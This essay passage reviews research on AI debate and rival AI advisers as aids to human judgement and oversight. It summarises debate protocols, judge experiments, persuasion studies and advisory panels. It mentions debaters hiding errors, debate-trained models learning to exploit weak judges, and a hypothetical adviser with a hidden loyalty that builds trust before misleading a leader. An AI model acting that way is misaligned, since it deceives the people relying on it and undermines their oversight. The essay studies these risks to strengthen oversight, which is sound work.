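Barnes and Christiano describe how to build such an argument. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues for that sub-claim, then does the same with another. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

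They concluded that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough for debate to verify. An experienced diplomat may be right to feel 90% sure that a ceasefire will hold, yet be unable to write out reasons that an outsider could check. In a debate, the diplomat could lose to someone with worse judgement whose argument is easier to check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that a system gains nothing by hiding an error where nobody can find it. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each sub-claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach something a person can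 judge. If neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. When the prover hides an error, the estimator can give the steps low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a prover with a false claim, using about as much computing as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if it finds a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities change slightly.

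Suppose a rescue mission needs twenty independent steps to go right. If each is 99% likely to, the mission has an 82% chance of success, but if each is 95% likely to, it has a 36% chance. Few people can tell 99% from 95%, so no judge should trust an argument that the mission will succeed because each step probably will. An argument that needs only three of five independent pieces of evidence to be sound is stable, because its conclusion is more than 99% likely to hold whether each piece is 99% or 95% likely to be sound.

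One drawback is that some correct but delicate arguments lose. The result may then depend on which side has to prove its case. If the prover must show that an air strike will work, doubts count against the strike, but if it must show that waiting is safe, the same doubts favour the strike. An aide who assigns the roles therefore has some of the agenda-setter's power. The first version of the proof also defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem that the July 2026 version corrects.

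### Tests with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judges lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models argue about a story that the judges couldn't read. The models quoted passages from it as evidence, and human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

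Later experiments are closer to a leader's position because the judges already held opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. These judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as one about cloth masks, after questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their subject.

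| Judges | Right before and after a debate | Right before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues: sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues: all judges | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so the comparison shows what a second adviser adds when the first can't be trusted. In the COVID-19 study, an adviser arguing for the wrong answer talked people out of a right one in about half of 140 sessions. Judges with mainstream views lost a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with one adviser and 8.6% of debates. So the opposing adviser helped largely by stopping the other from misleading people who were already right. Among the sceptics, the difference between the final scores could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

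The gain in the larger study is less impressive than it looks, because judges could have made about half of it just by losing confidence in a false belief. Each question had two possible answers, so random guessing would have raised their score from 41.3% to 50%.

When Carro and colleagues took a vote among several people who had each read the debate, weighting each vote by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not help. Judges who were at least 85% sure after the debate were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of judgements were that confident.

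AI models were less reliable judges. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. A chief of staff who lets a weaker AI system judge between advisers may get back the belief the system started with.

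All these experiments use questions with a known answer, because researchers need one to score the judges. Heads of government rarely face such questions. They also have to decide what a result is worth and who should pay for it, and accuracy scores don't measure whether debate helps with that.

### Whether the contest rewards truth or skill

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style can decide a debate. They took detective stories with known solutions and had one AI system accuse the culprit and another accuse an innocent suspect. Both drew on the same evidence, and neither could invent facts. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical trick, either putting its preferred idea in the judge's mind early, slipping in a logical fallacy, using technical jargon or writing more.

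The tricks moved the verdicts of 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No single trick had a clear effect on its own. The researchers used only tricks that had already changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so an average piece of bad rhetoric might have less effect.

Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An aide can deal with this by showing half the staff one order and half the other, or by keeping each side from seeing the other's opening statement. The tricks are harder to remove. Only 30% of the judges identified the side that used one, although those who did were less likely to believe that side.

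AI systems are also very persuasive without an opponent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites recent experiments in which AI systems changed political opinions as effectively as professional political consultants and expert debaters. A leader who has learned to resist lobbyists may not have learned to resist these systems. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

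In the first of their own experiments, Jones and colleagues had 123 students discuss questions of science, logic and probability with an AI model that argued for an assigned answer. On the final question, which the students had been unsure about, they adopted the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true. The difference could be due to chance, but the experiment gave no evidence that true answers were easier to argue for.

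Having an opponent argue back should help the judge, and in Khan's experiment it did. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, probably because the honest side had better quotations to use. But debate training can also work against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which it improved a model's mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the weaker model judging them.

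So a contest seems to reward truth when the honest side has evidence that the judge can recognise as good, and otherwise to reward whichever side argues better. In the debate experiments in Engels and colleagues' *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), more capable judges did better, but making the dishonest side more capable made little difference because its opponent improved as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises the same research as finding that debate did best of four methods at any given gap in ability, but that all four did worse as the systems under supervision grew stronger.

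A leader who wants a fair debate between AI advisers can use two copies of one model, which are equally skilled but share the same blind spots. Models from rival companies may know different things, but one may be the better advocate. An aide can separate a model's skill from the strength of its case by having each model argue each side. If the leader prefers whichever side one model argues, she is responding to its skill and has not yet learned which option is better.

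### Several advisers at once

Many leaders will skip formal debates and ask several chatbots instead. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how people use such a panel in an online experiment with 348 participants. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a first guess, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer.

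People with three advisers did better than people with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, they were right about 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with one adviser. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than those with one on any task.

The explanation is that people tend to conform when advisers agree. On the income task, people who had the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers on a panel gave the wrong one, and 60% of the time when one of the three dissented. A single dissenter in a panel of five also reduced the pressure to conform on two of the tasks. But when five advisers split three to two, people became less confident on two tasks and no more accurate on any.

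The dissent that helped here came from an adviser that had reached a different answer from the same data, not from one playing a role, as a devil's advocate does in a committee. But these advisers were much simpler than a modern chatbot. Each was a small decision-making program that was right 70% of the time, with an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also presented only short arguments about strangers, and a leader reading five long briefs about a war would probably be more confused by disagreement among them.

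Deference also depends on how much people know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after hearing from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

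The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show how a defence minister would behave. But a minister who has used a chatbot for a year with some success, and has never studied how such systems fail, would seem to belong to the middle group, which trusted AI too much.

### If she cannot follow either argument

All this leads to the most serious objection to relying on rival AI advisers. During a banking panic, one system tells a president to guarantee every deposit in the country. Another tells her to close the three weakest banks tonight. Each supports its plan with twenty pages on liquidity and capital ratios, and she can follow neither. She still has to sign something, so she decides by one of three means, and each has a different effect on her control:

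- **Style.** She picks the clearer brief. The outcome then depends on which system writes better, and real authority has passed to the advisers or to the companies that trained them.
- **Prior belief.** She has always disliked bailouts, so she closes the banks. The decision is hers, but she would have made it without any advisers, and she has gained nothing from their knowledge.
- **Chance.** She picks the brief she read first, or the one on top. Nobody controls the outcome.

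In all three cases, an observer would see two real options, a lively argument and a president who can give a reason for her choice by repeating a sentence from the winning brief. She would seem to have passed the test of genuine choice without understanding the options. The test therefore has to check whether she would give the same reason if the options were presented differently. Her staff could try this in an exercise by having each system rewrite its rival's brief and then reversing the order of the briefs. If her preference changes, she was judging how the options were presented.

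The risk is real, but judges learn more than the objection implies. People in the COVID-19 experiment moved about seven points towards the truth after a debate, whichever views they began with. That is much better than chance but far short of what anyone would want for a decision about a banking system. Four replies to the objection suggest ways to do better.

**The president can choose among values and leave the facts to others.** Suppose both systems accept that guaranteeing the deposits might cost taxpayers £40 billion, and that closing the banks would lock 300,000 people out of their savings for a month. She needs no economics to decide who should bear the loss. Another president might decide differently, and each could explain why. An aide can help by asking each system to list the claims it accepts in the other's brief, to show her where they still disagree. Agreement between the systems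 doesn't prove a claim, since they may share an error. If they still disagree about whether the guarantee would stop the panic, she can't settle that by her values.

People care about an adviser's reasons as well as its verdict. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues' *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 121 people filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the family. The first adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons based on a competing value. The second argued from the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its reasons and its recommendation. When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the second adviser 40% of the time, about 8 percentage points more often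 than the third.

This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't only want to hear their own conclusion. But an adviser trying to move a president away from her own view could do it best by arguing in terms of what she cares about. It can introduce either plan with "You have always stood up for small savers." Participants were warier about handing over control. They declined every adviser in 12% of choices when they would only consult one, and in 38% when it would act for them.

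Decisions about values may also be harder to sway than decisions about facts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery and asked how much of a £97 prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with a chatbot, some with another person, and some received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more rational, more trustworthy and more inclined to agree with them than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

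The chatbot's own advice changed more than the participants' choices did. When asked directly how to split the money, it allocated the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested a figure in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested. A leader who wants to know what a system recommends should therefore ask before she discusses the matter with it.

**Her staff can follow the argument for her.** A president has economists who understand capital ratios, and she can ask three of them which brief is better. The economists may then be the ones settling the outcome, but she has known them for years, can question them in plain language and can dismiss them. Carro and colleagues' results on voting suggest that the economists should each read the debate and give a verdict before they talk to one another. They should also report how sure they are, and the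 president should be told when they are split. If they always present her with an agreed recommendation, she is again only ratifying her advisers' choice, though these advisers are economists rather than chatbots.

**She can have the decisive claims checked.** A debate is meant to reduce a large disagreement to a small one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of two systems arguing over a long piece of software. They narrow the argument to which version of a component is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest. In the banking panic, the dispute might come down to whether one of the three banks has enough government bonds to borrow against, which a phone call to the central bank could settle.

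Attention to hard evidence seems to help ordinary judges as well. In the detective experiment, people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who were already better judges may have been more likely to look at the evidence, so telling a leader to do the same might not make her as accurate as they were. An aide can ask each system what single fact would change its recommendation, then send a person to check that fact. The person has to use a source outside the panel, because an intelligence file that the same systems summarised would not provide an independent check.

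This reply is weakest for arguments with many steps that all have to be right, which is also where Barnes and Christiano found debate weakest. For example, each claim in a plan to rebuild a country after a war may look sound when someone checks it, but the plan may still fail.

A leader who can't judge an argument can sometimes judge the adviser by track record, as people do with doctors. Jones and colleagues tested this with AI assistants that gave right answers always, half the time or never over a series of conversations. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the assistant that was always right 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48% of the time.

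Leaders rarely get quick, clear feedback on their decisions. A president may wait ten years to learn if a bank rescue was wise, and even then economists will disagree. Her staff can more quickly build a record of each AI system's accuracy by asking it hundreds of forecasting questions that events will settle within weeks, such as next month's inflation figure or the result of a foreign election. But a system that is good at predicting inflation may be poor at predicting how a neighbouring country will react to a blockade, so the record should cover questions as close as possible to the one she faces.

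An adviser's good record also protects a leader much better against incompetence than against betrayal. In the experiment with feedback, 24 students saw the assistant give the right answer four times in a row. When it then argued for a false answer, 23 of them believed it. A system with a hidden loyalty could earn a leader's trust in the same way before misleading her.

A leader also can't tell from a bad record alone why an AI adviser gives wrong answers. Students who had heard only wrong answers knew that the assistant was unreliable. But when Jones and colleagues asked whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, the students rated the two explanations as about equally likely. A leader in their position would know to stop taking the system's advice, but not whether to report a fault to its maker or ask her intelligence service to investigate it.
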